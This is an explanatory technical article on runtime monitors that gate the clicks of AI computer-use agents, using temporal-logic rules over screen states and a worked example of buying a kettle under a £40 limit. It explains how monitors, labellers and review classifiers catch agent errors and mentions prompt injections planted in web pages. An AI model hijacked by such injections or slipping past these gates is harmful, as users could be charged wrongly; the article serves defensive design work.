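# Runtime monitoring of GUI agents with temporal logic over screen states

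## How a GUI agent works and what a temporal rule says

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI) by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes against a fixed set of rules before the action takes effect. Some rules concern only what the screen shows at that moment. Others concern order and time, such as a rule that the agent may not send a payment until the screen has shown the total. Temporal logic is a notation for stating such rules exactly.

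*Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces today's agents back to software testing and robotic process automation, in which scripts repeat office routines. These scripts follow fixed steps, and someone has to rewrite them when a layout changes. A GUI agent replaces the script with a language model, usually one that also reads images, so it can act on a request in plain language and cope with an unfamiliar page. However, an agent is less predictable than a script, because nobody knows in advance where it will click.

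### The loop from screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most £40 and have it sent to the user's home. The agent takes a screenshot of the shop's website, reasons about it and proposes an action; a fresh screenshot then shows the result, and the cycle starts again. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write one turn of this loop as

aₜ ∼ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

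where g is the user's goal, oₜ the current observation of the interface, mₜ whatever the agent retains from earlier steps, and aₜ the next action. The letter π stands for the agent's way of choosing. The sign ∼ means that the action is a draw from a probability distribution, so the same screen need not lead to the same click twice.

The developer writes a program that runs the loop. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, this program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with actions to perform, such as taking a screenshot, left-clicking at (512, 742) or typing some text. The program performs these actions on a virtual machine and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no further actions. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for its own models.

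The model therefore never controls the machine directly. Ordinary code runs between its request and the actual click, and a monitor can act there. The gate is the point between the agent and the operating system where that code allows, holds or blocks a proposed action.

A model's reply can contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and a final screenshot. Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to request it before each action in such a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation. A monitor should check each action for the same reason. It also needs a fresh view of the screen before each one, since the batch usually includes a screenshot only at the end.

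### Why the same click can be harmless or irreversible

The model requests a click as a pair of coordinates. A click at (640, 520) may enlarge a photograph of a kettle on a shop's product page, but on the last page of the checkout it may press the "Place order" button and charge the user's card. The effect of typing also depends on the screen, because text goes into whichever field has the keyboard focus. A list of forbidden actions would be of little use, because the harm depends on both the action and the screen on which it is performed. That screen can change while the model is still processing a screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) puts the reasoning time for one full-size screenshot at several seconds.

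Developers already write checks on the current screen. In sample code from OpenAI, an agent has to open the details of a parcel on a pickup page. The code permits a left click only if its coordinates fall inside the rectangle of one particular control, and it repeats the test just before sending the click in case the page has moved. This check is enough for that task, but it keeps no record of earlier screens, so it could not distinguish a first order from a second. Clicking the order button on an ordinary checkout page is right if the total is still the one the agent read earlier, but wrong if the agent has since switched to a more expensive delivery option.

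Agents are now good enough for people to hand them such tasks, and they still make mistakes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Epoch AI describes this benchmark as 108 long tasks in real desktop and web applications, each of which takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The score is OpenAI's own measurement, and the leaderboard kept by Steel lists it as a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. The share of tasks finished without a fault would be lower. (OpenAI has since launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.)

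For a monitor, the kind of failure matters more than the rate. The benchmark's paper, *OSWorld2.0*, found that an earlier generation of models rarely failed at basic control of the interface. Instead, they lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. However, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scores agents on intermediate steps, still finds click-based mistakes among the important failures. An agent can lose track of a constraint such as a £40 limit, but a program that stores the limit outside the model does not have this problem.

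### What a runtime monitor is

A monitor is a program that reads the record of a running system step by step and reports whether the system has broken a rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, as a lightweight complement to heavier methods that can be used even without a model of the system. *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, adds that a monitor in live operation can steer a program back to safety after a violation. With a GUI agent, the gate can intervene earlier and much more simply by not sending the click.

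Before release, a tester runs the agent on many sample tasks to estimate how often it goes wrong. The estimate helps in deciding whether to release the agent, but it doesn't protect a user during a run in which the agent holds their card details, on a shop page that may have changed since the tests. A runtime monitor checks that run, though it doesn't estimate how often the agent fails. Barringer and colleagues point out that the same monitor can also score recorded test runs, so a developer doesn't have to write the rules twice.

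Proof offers more than either because it also covers runs that have not happened yet. Model checking, the standard automatic form, takes a model S of the system and a formula φ and checks whether φ holds on every possible execution of S. The result applies to the real system only as far as S is accurate. Here the system consists of a neural network, a browser and somebody else's website, and nobody has a usable model of that combination. Bollig calls a system without a reliable model a black box. Such a system still produces executions that a monitor can read.

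The closest alternative to a monitor is a second AI model that reviews each step. Anthropic runs classifiers of this general sort, which scan screenshots for prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page to hijack the agent) and prompt Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Unlike a monitor, a reviewing model can catch problems that no one thought to write a rule about, such as a shop that looks fraudulent. But its answer is a judgement, so no one can predict exactly what it will let through. A rule in logic gives the same verdict on the same record every time, and its author can point to the step that broke it. A rule is also faster to check. Bai and colleagues cite a 2025 study, OSWorld-Human, in which planning, judging and reflection already took up most of an agent's running time, and a reviewing model adds to that time.

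The monitor's logic is exact, but its reading of the screen may not be. A component called the labeller turns the screen into statements that are true or false, and it may itself be a neural network. If the labeller reads £48 as £40, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to a wrong fact.

Such a monitor combines parts from runtime verification, temporal-logic testing of web interfaces, perception logics for automated driving, and phone-agent safeguards such as VeriSafe Agent. The combination is new, and no published system appears to include all the parts. Closely related work from this year includes *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), in which a verifier checks fresh observations of the screen against constraints, and *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026).

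### Three rules for buying a kettle

The user's request leaves a good deal unsaid. Three rules make part of it explicit:

1. The agent may click "Place order" only when nothing covers the button.
2. It may do so only if a summary with the right address and a total of at most £40 has appeared since the last change to the order.
3. It may do so only once.

Rule 1 guards against a cookie banner or pop-up that covers the button and receives the click. It needs only the current screen. Rule 2 needs history, because the page with the final button may not show the total, and a total that was right a minute ago may be out of date. Rule 3 guards against repeated clicks on a slow website, where an agent that clicks, sees no reaction and clicks again may buy two kettles.

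### Traces and propositions

To apply these rules a monitor needs a record in a suitable form. A screen state is what the display shows at one moment. A position is one screen state together with the action the agent proposes on it, and a trace is the sequence of positions from the start of the task to now. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each position. Four of them will do for the kettle:

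- *place*: the proposed action is a click on "Place order".
- *clear*: the "Place order" button is on the screen and nothing covers it.
- *summary*: the screen shows an order summary with the user's home address and a total of at most £40.
- *change*: the proposed action alters the order, for instance its quantity or its delivery option.

In this short trace, the agent sends the actions at positions 2, 3 and 4 as one batch, so it never looks at the new total before it tries to order. The gate blocks the click at position 4.

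| Position | Screen state | Proposed action | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product page, kettle at £36 with free delivery | Click "Buy now" | *change* |
| 2 | Top of checkout page: home address, total £36 | Select express delivery, £6 extra | *summary*, *change* |
| 3 | Top of checkout page: home address, total £42 | Scroll down | none |
| 4 | Bottom of checkout page: button in view, no total | Click "Place order" | *place*, *clear* |
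| 5 | The same | Scroll up | *clear* |
| 6 | Top of checkout page: home address, total £42 | Select free delivery | *change* |
| 7 | Top of checkout page: home address, total £36 | Scroll down | *summary* |
| 8 | Bottom of checkout page: button in view, no total | Click "Place order" | *place*, *clear* |

The monitor uses only the last column. In Bollig's formal account, a trace is a word, and each letter is the set of propositions that hold at one position. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 different letters. The trace omits everything else about the screen, including the seller's name and the colour of the kettle, so a rule about the seller would need its own proposition.

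### The temporal operators

Ordinary logic combines propositions at a single position, using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that relate one position to others. G, F, X and U refer to later positions in the trace, and Y, O and S refer to earlier ones.

| Operator | Holds now if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later position | G(*place* → *clear*): whenever the agent proposes the order click, nothing covers the button |
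| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later position | F *receipt*: the shop shows a receipt sooner or later |
| X p (next) | there is a next position and p holds there | X *summary*: the next screen shows a correct summary |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that | ¬*place* U *summary*: no order click comes before the first correct summary |
| Y p (previously) | there is a previous position and p held there | Y *change*: the action just before this one altered the order |
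| O p (once) | p holds now or held at some earlier position | O *summary*: a correct summary has appeared at some time |
| p S q (since) | q held at some position up to now, and p has held at every later position up to now | ¬*change* S *summary*: a correct summary has appeared, and no later action has altered the order |

"Since" does most of the work in rule 2, and its definition repays a slow reading. "Up to now" includes the present position. If q holds now, there are no later positions to check and p S q is true at once. Barringer and colleagues define the operator by an equation that comes to the same thing:

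p S q = q ∨ (p ∧ Y(p S q))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so p S q holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and p S q held one position ago. Bollig's basic "since" is a strict version, which requires q at an earlier position and ignores whether p holds now. If a short checkout page shows the total and the button together for the first time, the strict version would not count the summary on the screen at the moment of the click. Anyone who copies a formula into another tool should check which version that tool uses.

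The trace above also contains a trap. Rule 2 looks like a direct case of ¬*change* S *summary*, and at position 4 that formula is true: a correct summary appeared at position 2, and the actions at positions 3 and 4 leave the order alone. Yet the order now costs £42. The trouble is that position 2 pairs the £36 summary with the very action that makes it out of date, and "since" begins to check for changes only at position 3. The repair is to count a summary only where the agent proposes no change on the same screen:

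¬*change* S (*summary* ∧ ¬*change*)

This is false at position 4, so the gate blocks the click. It is true at position 8, because position 7 shows the right total and nothing has altered the order since. Rule 3 permits only one order, and at position 8 the agent proposes the order click for the second time. The blocked click at position 4 must not count as the permitted order, or a single early block would permanently prevent the agent from placing it.

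### Safety and liveness

Barringer and colleagues define the two kinds of property in the usual way. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. G(*place* → *clear*) is a safety property because a single order click on a covered button violates it. F *receipt* is a liveness property. However long the agent has gone without a receipt, one may still appear on the next screen, so no single action breaks the rule and the gate has nothing to block.

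Bollig's monitors therefore have three verdicts: true, false and "?" for undecided. If the monitor has no model of the system, G(*place* → *clear*) stays at "?" unless the rule is broken, when it changes to false. F *receipt* also starts at "?" and can only change to true. When the task ends, a monitor can decide the rules still at "?". The EAGLE system of Barringer and colleagues counts an unfulfilled "eventually" as false at the end of the trace and an unbroken "always" as true. A log entry such as "order placed, no receipt" is useful, but it comes too late to prevent the problem.

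"Until" combines a prohibition with a requirement. The formula ¬*place* U *summary* forbids the agent from clicking to place the order before a correct summary appears, and requires that the summary eventually appear. If every kettle in the shop costs £55 and the agent rightly gives up, the formula is false at the end even though the agent did no harm. Barringer and colleagues define a weaker operator, "unless", which keeps the prohibition without requiring the summary to appear.

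All three kettle rules are safety properties. Each has the form "always, if the agent proposes the order click, then some condition holds now or held before", so when the agent proposes the click, the trace already contains everything needed to decide whether the rule is met. A little evidence suggests that many useful rules fit this pattern. *Agentproof* (2026), which applies temporal logic to workflow graphs (maps of the steps an agent program may take), found that all 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation were safety properties. That is a small sample, and the policies concern workflows rather than screens. Still, people who write rules for agents mostly want to forbid things, and a gate can enforce prohibitions.

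## Turning a screen into facts that a rule can test

At each position of the trace, the propositions get their values from the labeller, a function of the form

L(s, a) = v

where s is the screen state, a the proposed action, and v a list that gives every proposition one of three values: true, false or unknown. The action has to be an input because some propositions concern what the agent is about to do. L has no memory, so anything that depends on earlier positions belongs to the temporal operators. This makes the labeller easy to test, since a person can take one screenshot and one action, work out the right values by eye and compare.

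### How finely to divide the facts

A sensible choice for the kettle rules is one proposition for each fact that can be wrong independently of the others and that a person can check by looking at the screen. With a single proposition, "this order is what the user asked for", the formula would be trivial, but the labeller would have to judge the whole order at once, and the log would not show what went wrong. With one proposition for every element on the page, the formulas would break whenever the shop moved a button.

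By that standard the earlier proposition *summary* was too coarse, because it joined the address to the total. Four propositions do better:

- *tot*: the total shown is at most £40.
- *addr*: the delivery address shown is the user's home.
- *edit*: the proposed action changes the order.
- *order*: the proposed action clicks "Place order".

The last two replace *change* and *place* and keep their meanings. The condition in rule 2 becomes ¬*edit* S (*tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*), which still requires the total and the address on one screen. If a shop shows them on separate pages, the author can write one "since" for each fact, which was not possible with *summary*. The £40 limit is part of *tot*, so a user with a larger budget can change the number in the labeller without changing the formula.

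### Where the labeller can get its facts

Five sources are available, and they differ in what they leave out and in who could make them misleading.

| Source | Supplies | Omits | Who could falsify it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | What a user would see, in any application | Off-screen content, structure, guaranteed exact text | The site or app, an advertiser, any program that draws on the screen | A model run for each new screen |
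| Accessibility tree | Names, types, states and positions of elements | Controls that the developer did not expose | The site or app | Separate code for each operating system |
| DOM | Elements of a web page, with exact text | Native applications, text inside images | The site's scripts, browser extensions | Search patterns for each site |
| Window list | Open windows, with titles, positions and stacking order | Everything inside a window | A program that chooses a false title | Very little |
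| Declared state | Exact values, such as the total in pence | Whatever the developer left out, and how the screen looks | The developer | Work by every developer |

Text recognition takes the screen's pixels and returns strings with their positions. An element detector returns a bounding box for each element it finds, which is the rectangle the element occupies in screen coordinates, usually with a confidence score. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can answer a question about the screen or list its elements.

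Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026), in *TargetFinder*, trained small detectors on 468 hand-annotated desktop screenshots and tested them on 52 others. Of the boxes their main detector proposed, 93.6% matched a real element (its precision), and it found 84.0% of the elements present (its recall). Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. OmniParser, a widely used screen parser, reached 75.3% precision and 65.1% recall. An average screen has about 73 elements, so the main detector misses around a dozen. On older software, its precision fell to 72.4% and its recall to 66.9%. Some of the error lies in the task itself, because human annotators also disagree. When three people annotated 15 of the screenshots again, their agreement with the original annotator was 0.933 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.885 for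 the detector.

Other tests give much lower scores. Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenParse*, compared the area covered by all predicted boxes with the area covered by the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On web pages, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.294 and OmniParser v2 scored 0.270, while their own small model, trained on pages of the same kind, scored 0.606. But on screenshots from desktop programs, their model scored only 0.251, below OmniParser v2 at 0.361. Anyone building a labeller should therefore test it on the kind of screens it will be used on.

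General models did worst in office software. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every usable control in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had F1 scores between 0.019 and 0.128, while OmniParser exceeded 0.40. The OpenAI models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The reference answers came from the Windows accessibility interface, so a parser lost marks for finding a real control that the interface omitted.

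A monitor can ignore most of the page, so it needs less than these tests require. But it needs exact text, which the tests hardly measure. Mu and colleagues score an element's name by how close its meaning is to the true name's, so the score might barely change if a parser read £36 as £86. Detecting which options are selected is also difficult. *See, Think, Act* (2025) reports that agents still have trouble telling whether a switch is on or off.

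Speed is less of an obstacle. The small model from Gurbuz and colleagues takes 276 milliseconds per screen on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 1.3 seconds for general models with two billion parameters. TargetFinder takes less than 210 milliseconds on a consumer laptop.

The accessibility tree is a structured list of interface elements that operating systems and browsers expose to screen readers and similar software. *OSWorld* (2024) describes nodes that can hold an element's type, position and state, such as whether a box is ticked. The labeller can then look up which delivery option is selected instead of judging it from a few coloured pixels.

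The tree's completeness depends on the application's developer. Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025), in *Screen2AX*, examined 99 popular macOS applications and found a full tree in 36.4%, a partial one in 45.9% and none in 17.7%. In a random sample of 452 applications, a third or fewer had a full tree. These figures are optimistic because the reviewers judged only boxes and groupings, not descriptions. Muryn and colleagues also list elements with the wrong type, shifted boxes, and pop-ups that leave the elements beneath them marked as visible. Because of that last fault, a labeller that relied on the tree could report *clear* as true when a cookie banner covers the order button.

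Phones have a similar gap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted descriptions in a collection of Android screens from 2024. Their rule requires a description for images and controls that show no text, and 57.27% of these elements had one. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the share was 27.21%. (A 2017 collection had 17.74% overall, but it covers different apps, so the two figures do not establish a trend.) A "Place order" button normally shows its name, but the bare plus sign that raises the quantity may have none, and *edit* depends on that control. A shop app's checkout is also hidden from the tree if the app displays it in a web view (an embedded browser).

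The **document object model (DOM)** is the browser's internal tree of the elements on a web page. It contains the total as exact text, so no digit recognition is needed. It also contains much that users don't see. When Gurbuz and colleagues built their dataset from the DOM, they had to filter out hidden elements, off-screen elements and near-duplicates. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind users, warns that the DOM, the accessibility tree and the visible page may differ on dynamic sites.

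Bai and colleagues cite raw DOMs of up to 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), which is a lot of text to process if a model reads the whole tree at every step. A program that looks up one element by a search pattern avoids this problem, but someone has to write the pattern for each shop and repair it after a redesign.

**The window list and declared state.** The operating system's window list shows whether the browser is in front and whether another program's window overlaps it, but it has no information about a banner inside the page. Declared state does describe the page's contents, because the shop's developer publishes the total, the address and the effect of each control in a form that programs can read. VeriSafe Agent offers phone developers a library for publishing this state. The facts are exact, but they are available only where a developer has published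 them.

Combining sources helps when one of them is accidentally incomplete or wrong. Some controls in macOS System Settings have no accessibility tree, and *ScaleCUA* (2025) filled the gap by running OmniParser on the screenshot. *Tactile* (2026), whose agents work from accessibility data, calls for stronger consistency checks between that data, recognised text and visual evidence. The simplest such check for a monitor is to accept a total only if two sources agree on it. This does not protect against a dishonest shop, because the shop controls the pixels, the accessibility tree and the DOM.

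### Reading the order summary

Gurbuz and colleagues define a parsed screen as a set of elements, each with a box, a type and any visible text. At position 7 of the kettle trace, the agent is at the top of the checkout page and proposes to scroll down. With a confidence score added, the parsed screen might look like this, where boxes give the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels.

| Type | Text | Box | Confidence |
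|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Deliver to: 14 Mill Lane, York | (100, 180, 520, 230) | 0.95 |
| Option, selected | Free delivery | (100, 300, 420, 330) | 0.93 |
| Option | Express delivery, £6.00 | (100, 340, 420, 370) | 0.92 |
| Text | Kettle | (760, 190, 840, 220) | 0.97 |
| Text | £36.00 | (1040, 190, 1120, 220) | 0.96 |
| Text | Total | (760, 300, 830, 330) | 0.97 |
| Text | £36.00 | (1040, 300, 1120, 330) | 0.91 |

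To derive *tot*, the labeller finds the word "Total", takes the amount to its right on the same line, converts it to 3,600 pence and compares it with 4,000, which gives true. The position matters because the page also shows the kettle's price, which here happens to equal the total. The labeller must also match "Total" exactly, or it would accept "Total savings £4.00". If two different amounts qualify, it should return unknown.

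*addr* is true if the address on the page matches the one the user gave, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The comparison should not ignore small differences in general, since 14 Mill Lane and 41 Mill Lane are different addresses that differ only by two swapped digits. If the page shortens the line to "14 Mill La…", *addr* is unknown. Here the address matches, so *addr* is true.

Both *edit* and *order* are false at position 7, because scrolling changes nothing. For a click, the labeller has to find the element underneath. It can use the method Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied to their recorded clicks, which takes the deepest element in the tree whose box contains the point. If that element isn't clickable, the method moves up to the nearest enclosing element that is. They needed this second step for 43.71% of the clicks they resolved, presumably because a click often lands on the text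 or icon inside a button. Another 18.42% of clicks ended on an element with no clickable element around it, so a labeller will regularly be unable to look up a click's effect.

At position 8 the agent proposes a click at (640, 520), and the "Place order" button occupies (560, 500, 720, 540). The point lies inside the box, so *order* is true. *edit* is false because the button submits the order without altering it. Neither the total nor the address is on the screen, so *tot* and *addr* are unknown.

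These definitions need care. Pressing Enter while the button has keyboard focus also places the order, so *order* has to cover that key. On another website, the button may read "Pay now", and "Buy now", which opened the checkout in this shop, may charge the card at once. A safe definition of *edit* is false only for a short list of actions known to be harmless, such as scrolling, and true or unknown for everything else.

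### Why "unknown" is not "false"

Suppose a loading symbol hides the total. If the labeller reports *tot* as false, the gate may needlessly block an acceptable order. But if the agent clicks an unnamed icon that raises the quantity, and the labeller reports *edit* as false because it cannot identify the icon's function, the monitor still treats the old total as current and lets the agent buy two kettles. Reporting false when in doubt is therefore cautious for facts that a rule requires to be true, but reckless for facts that a rule requires to be false. Always reporting true has the opposite effect.

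The third value avoids the guess. The usual rules for calculating with it come from the logician Stephen Kleene, and they return a definite answer only where the missing fact could not change it:

- ¬unknown is unknown.
- false ∧ unknown is false, and true ∧ unknown is unknown.
- true ∨ unknown is true, and false ∨ unknown is unknown.

After the click on the nameless icon, the condition in rule 2 is unknown. It becomes true again once the agent sees a correct summary and proposes no change on that screen, so resolving the doubt takes one more look at the page. At position 8 the condition stays true even though *tot* and *addr* are unknown, because it was true at position 7 and the click does not edit the order. At position 4 it becomes unknown, whereas the two-valued version gave false. A gate that sends an order click only when the condition is true still blocks an order click there.

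A total that is off the screen should also be marked unknown. Otherwise ¬*tot* would hold on the shop's home page and trigger a rule that the agent must warn the user whenever the total exceeds the limit. The log should still record why a value is unknown, since scrolling helps with an off-screen total but not with a blurred one.

Unlike Bollig's "?" verdict on a rule, which later positions may settle, an unknown proposition reflects a failure to read the present screen.

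The labeller also needs a confidence threshold below which it returns unknown. TargetFinder lets its user adjust a similar threshold, and raising it gives fewer false detections but more missed elements. The default maximises F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. For a payment, accepting a wrong total as fact does more harm than returning an extra unknown, so a threshold higher than the default makes sense. A detector's score applies to the element and its box, so it can be high even when text recognition has misread the digits inside. A score of 0.91 also does not mean a 91% chance of being right unless someone has checked the detector's scores against its actual errors.

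### When to take the snapshot

A snapshot after each action adds useful information to the one before it. Mu and colleagues record the full interface state at both points. A monitor could use the second record to check whether the total rose after a click on "Express delivery".

A reading taken while a page is still loading can also be wrong. A checkout may show £36 for a second before it adds the delivery charge. To avoid this, the labeller can repeat its reading until two successive results agree. It should compare the propositions rather than the raw pixels, because an animated advertisement keeps the pixels changing. If the readings still disagree after a few seconds, the value is unknown.

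Continuous observation catches changes that appear and disappear between actions, such as a brief warning that an item is out of stock. TargetFinder does this using 4% to 7% of the processor on a 2023 MacBook Pro. It captures the screen 30 times a second, compares a small greyscale copy with the previous one, and runs its detector only when the difference passes a threshold. A monitor that used the same method could miss small but important changes. When £36 becomes £42, very few pixels change, and the difference in a shrunken copy might fall below the threshold. Reading the screen again at full resolution before any consequential click removes that risk. The extra snapshots become positions without a proposed action, where *edit* and *order* are false.

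For the kettle, it seems best to combine these schedules by reading the screen once it settles after each action and again just before an order click. The screen can still change between the last snapshot and the click, which is a problem for the gate.

### Why the propositions are most of the work

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated robots in kitchen and tabletop tasks against temporal rules. For instance, a robot that has touched raw meat must not touch clean food until someone sanitises it. The paper's overview lists ten rule templates, almost all one line long, while the working system has 20 specifications over 52 propositions. The system reads contacts, positions and speeds directly from the simulator, data that the robot's control policy does not receive.

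One template requires that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release. "Grasped" means that at least two parts of the fingers touch the object and the finger joints have closed past a set point. "Stable" means that the object slips less than 3 centimetres and turns less than 0.3 radians relative to the gripper between consecutive frames, which are 50 milliseconds apart. Contact readings flicker even in a simulator, so a change in what the robot holds counts only after it has lasted five frames. Engineers call this debouncing. Waiting for two matching readings of a total serves the same purpose on a screen.

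Huang and colleagues also had to split and repair several formula templates. Read literally, the grasp template, for example, would count a violation if the recording ended while the robot was still holding the object correctly. But they use the same specifications in both simulators, and only the code that computes the propositions differs. The kettle rules should likewise carry over to a second shop, though much of the labeller would need new work.

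The exact thresholds may matter less than expected. Huang and colleagues varied seven of them and compared the resulting verdicts with 100 that people had confirmed. Only the tolerance for forbidden contact affected the agreement. But the test used perfect readings. A real robot, they say, would have to estimate the same facts from noisy sensors, which would make the verdicts less reliable by an amount nobody has yet measured. A monitor that works from screenshots also has to estimate its facts from imperfect readings.

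## Writing rules about layout

A rule has to specify where words appear on the screen as well as what they are, because the same word can mean different things in different places. On one checkout page, "Total" can appear in the order summary, an advert, and a dialog offering a guarantee, but only the order summary gives the cost of the order. A "Continue" button accepts cookies in a cookie banner but may move the purchase forward in the checkout. Position also matters when the agent clicks, because the top element at that point normally receives the click, even if the agent was aiming at a different one.

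### Relations between bounding boxes

Layout rules compare the elements' bounding boxes, which the labeller already has from the pixels or an interface tree. In the definitions below, vertical positions increase downwards from the top of the screen.

| Relation | Holds if |
|---|---|
| contains(A, B) | all of B lies within A |
| overlaps(A, B) | A and B share some area |
| sameRow(A, B) | the vertical stretch A and B share is at least half the height of the shorter one |
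| rightOf(A, B) | A's left edge is at or beyond B's right edge |
| inPanel(B, P) | P is the nearest panel behind B that contains B (a dialog, an advert or an order summary, for example) |
| coveredBy(B, C) | B and C overlap, C is in front, and C is not part of B |
| topmostAt(B, p) | the point p lies in B, and nothing in front of B contains p, except parts of B |

The first four need only the edges of the boxes. The other three also need the stacking order, because two overlapping boxes have the same coordinates whichever is in front. The window list gives this order for whole windows, and a browser can report which element is on top at a given point. A labeller that works from pixels has to infer the order, for instance from a dialog that interrupts the outline of a button.

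The exception for parts of B is easy to forget. A button's caption, such as "Place order", is often a separate element in front of the button, and without the exception it would count as covering the button.

*GUICop* (Hammoud, Zaraket and Masri, 2016) is a tool that tests Java programs using relations of this kind. Its specification language has eleven positional operators, including `above`, `leftto`, `contains`, `over` (for overlap) and four kinds of alignment. One specification requires a horizontal scrollbar to appear inside an edit box, below the text, when the text is wider than the box. GUICop records every rectangle, line and piece of text that the program draws, and a solver searches the record for shapes that fit the description, so the tester doesn't name a particular edit box.

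Hammoud and colleagues argue that the usual tree of interface elements is not expressive enough for layout rules. It records that a dialog contains a YES button and a NO button, but not that YES is to the left of NO. This is true if the tree holds only parent-child relationships, but nodes in an accessibility tree can also hold positions, from which a program can work out that YES is to the left.

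Hammoud and colleagues tried GUICop on eight defects in four open-source Java programs, half of them real and half injected, and found a ninth. They wrote the specifications to match the defects and performed the triggering steps by hand. The test therefore shows that layout relations can describe real display faults, but it is weak evidence of how many faults a general set of rules would catch. GUICop checks one moment at a time. It records the order in which shapes were drawn, but Hammoud and colleagues left temporal operators to future work.

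### The order button and the total in pixels

Suppose a second shop shows its order summary and its "Place order" button on one wide page. The kettle costs £36, and express delivery has raised the total to £42. A dialog offering a guarantee has just opened. The table gives each box as (left, top, right, bottom), first as captured and then with the whole screen enlarged by a factor of 1.25.

| Element | Original box | Box at 1.25 times the size |
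|---|---|---|
| "Place order" button | (740, 618, 900, 662) | (925, 772.5, 1125, 827.5) |
| Guarantee dialog | (660, 560, 1000, 720) | (825, 700, 1250, 900) |
| Subtotal amount, £36.00 | (1500, 360, 1570, 384) | (1875, 450, 1962.5, 480) |
| "Total" label | (1300, 400, 1360, 424) | (1625, 500, 1700, 530) |
| Total amount, £42.00 | (1500, 400, 1570, 424) | (1875, 500, 1962.5, 530) |

The agent proposes a click at (820, 640), the centre of the button. A rule that only checks whether the click falls inside the button's rectangle would allow it. But the dialog is in front of the button and spans 660 to 1000 horizontally and 560 to 720 vertically, so it covers that point. If the dialog's "Add guarantee" button is there, the click adds a guarantee to the order.

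Rule 1, G(*order* → *clear*), should block this click, but whether it does depends on how the labeller defines *order*. If *order* required the button to be topmost at the click point, it would be false here and the rule would allow the click. A click on a covered button could then hardly ever break the rule. So *order* should be true whenever the click point lies in the button's box, even if the button is covered, while *edit* should depend on the topmost element, since the click will affect that element. A labeller that works only from pixels may not detect the hidden button. It would then treat the click as a click on the dialog, and blocking it would require a separate rule about dialogs.

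The rule's author must decide how to treat a partly covered button. A chat bubble at (880, 640, 960, 720) would hide a 20 by 22 pixel corner of the button, or 6.25% of its area. A click at the centre would still reach the button, but *clear* would be false and the gate would block a harmless order. The rule could ignore small overlaps as long as the button is still topmost at the click point. For a payment, blocking on any overlap is probably better, since the agent can usually close the bubble and try again.

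The labeller finds the total as before, by searching the row to the right of "Total". The label and the £42.00 both run vertically from 400 to 424, so they share their full height. The £36 subtotal ends at 384, 16 pixels above the label, so it shares none. The row test is essential because the subtotal is also to the right of the label. Choosing the nearest price would be much riskier, because the £42.00 is 205 pixels from the label, measured between centres, and the subtotal is about 209. An error of a few pixels in one box could make the labeller report £36 and let the agent exceed the limit.

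On the enlarged screen, any rule with fixed coordinates fails. The point (820, 640) misses the button by more than 100 pixels, and misses the dialog by 5 pixels along one axis and 60 along the other. The region that held the total contains neither amount. All the relations still hold, because enlarging the screen multiplies both sides of every comparison by the same number. But the click must use the same scale as the boxes. If the agent works from the smaller screenshot, the program must convert its click to (1025, 800) before the labeller tests it.

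### Tolerances

Enlarging the screen produces half-pixels, which software rounds up or down, and detectors place edges a few pixels off. A rule that required two top edges to be exactly equal would therefore often fail even when the elements are aligned. It would also fail when a shop shows the total in larger type than its label.

A tolerance fixed in pixels solves this for only one screen size, so the row test uses a proportion. In the original layout, the total's box could be up to 12 pixels too high or too low and still share half its height with the label. The subtotal's box would have to be 28 pixels too low before the test accepted it. Both margins grow with the screen. For containment, the rule can similarly require that at least 90% of an element's area lies inside the panel.

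### Scrolling, narrow windows and translated text

Scrolling moves the contents of a page together, so the spatial relations between them don't change. But elements fixed to the window, such as a cookie bar along the bottom edge, stay in place and can cover a button that was uncovered before. The labeller therefore has to check for covered elements again after every scroll. It should also return unknown for an element cut off by the edge of the window, because a truncated amount may look complete.

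Many websites change their layout when the window is narrow. On a phone-sized page the total may appear below its label, where the row test doesn't find it. *tot* is then unknown and the gate blocks the order, which is inconvenient but safe. The author can add a second definition that accepts a price directly below the label if their left edges line up. On the wide page, the line below the total might be "You save £4.00", so the second definition should apply only when the labeller has recognised the narrow layout.

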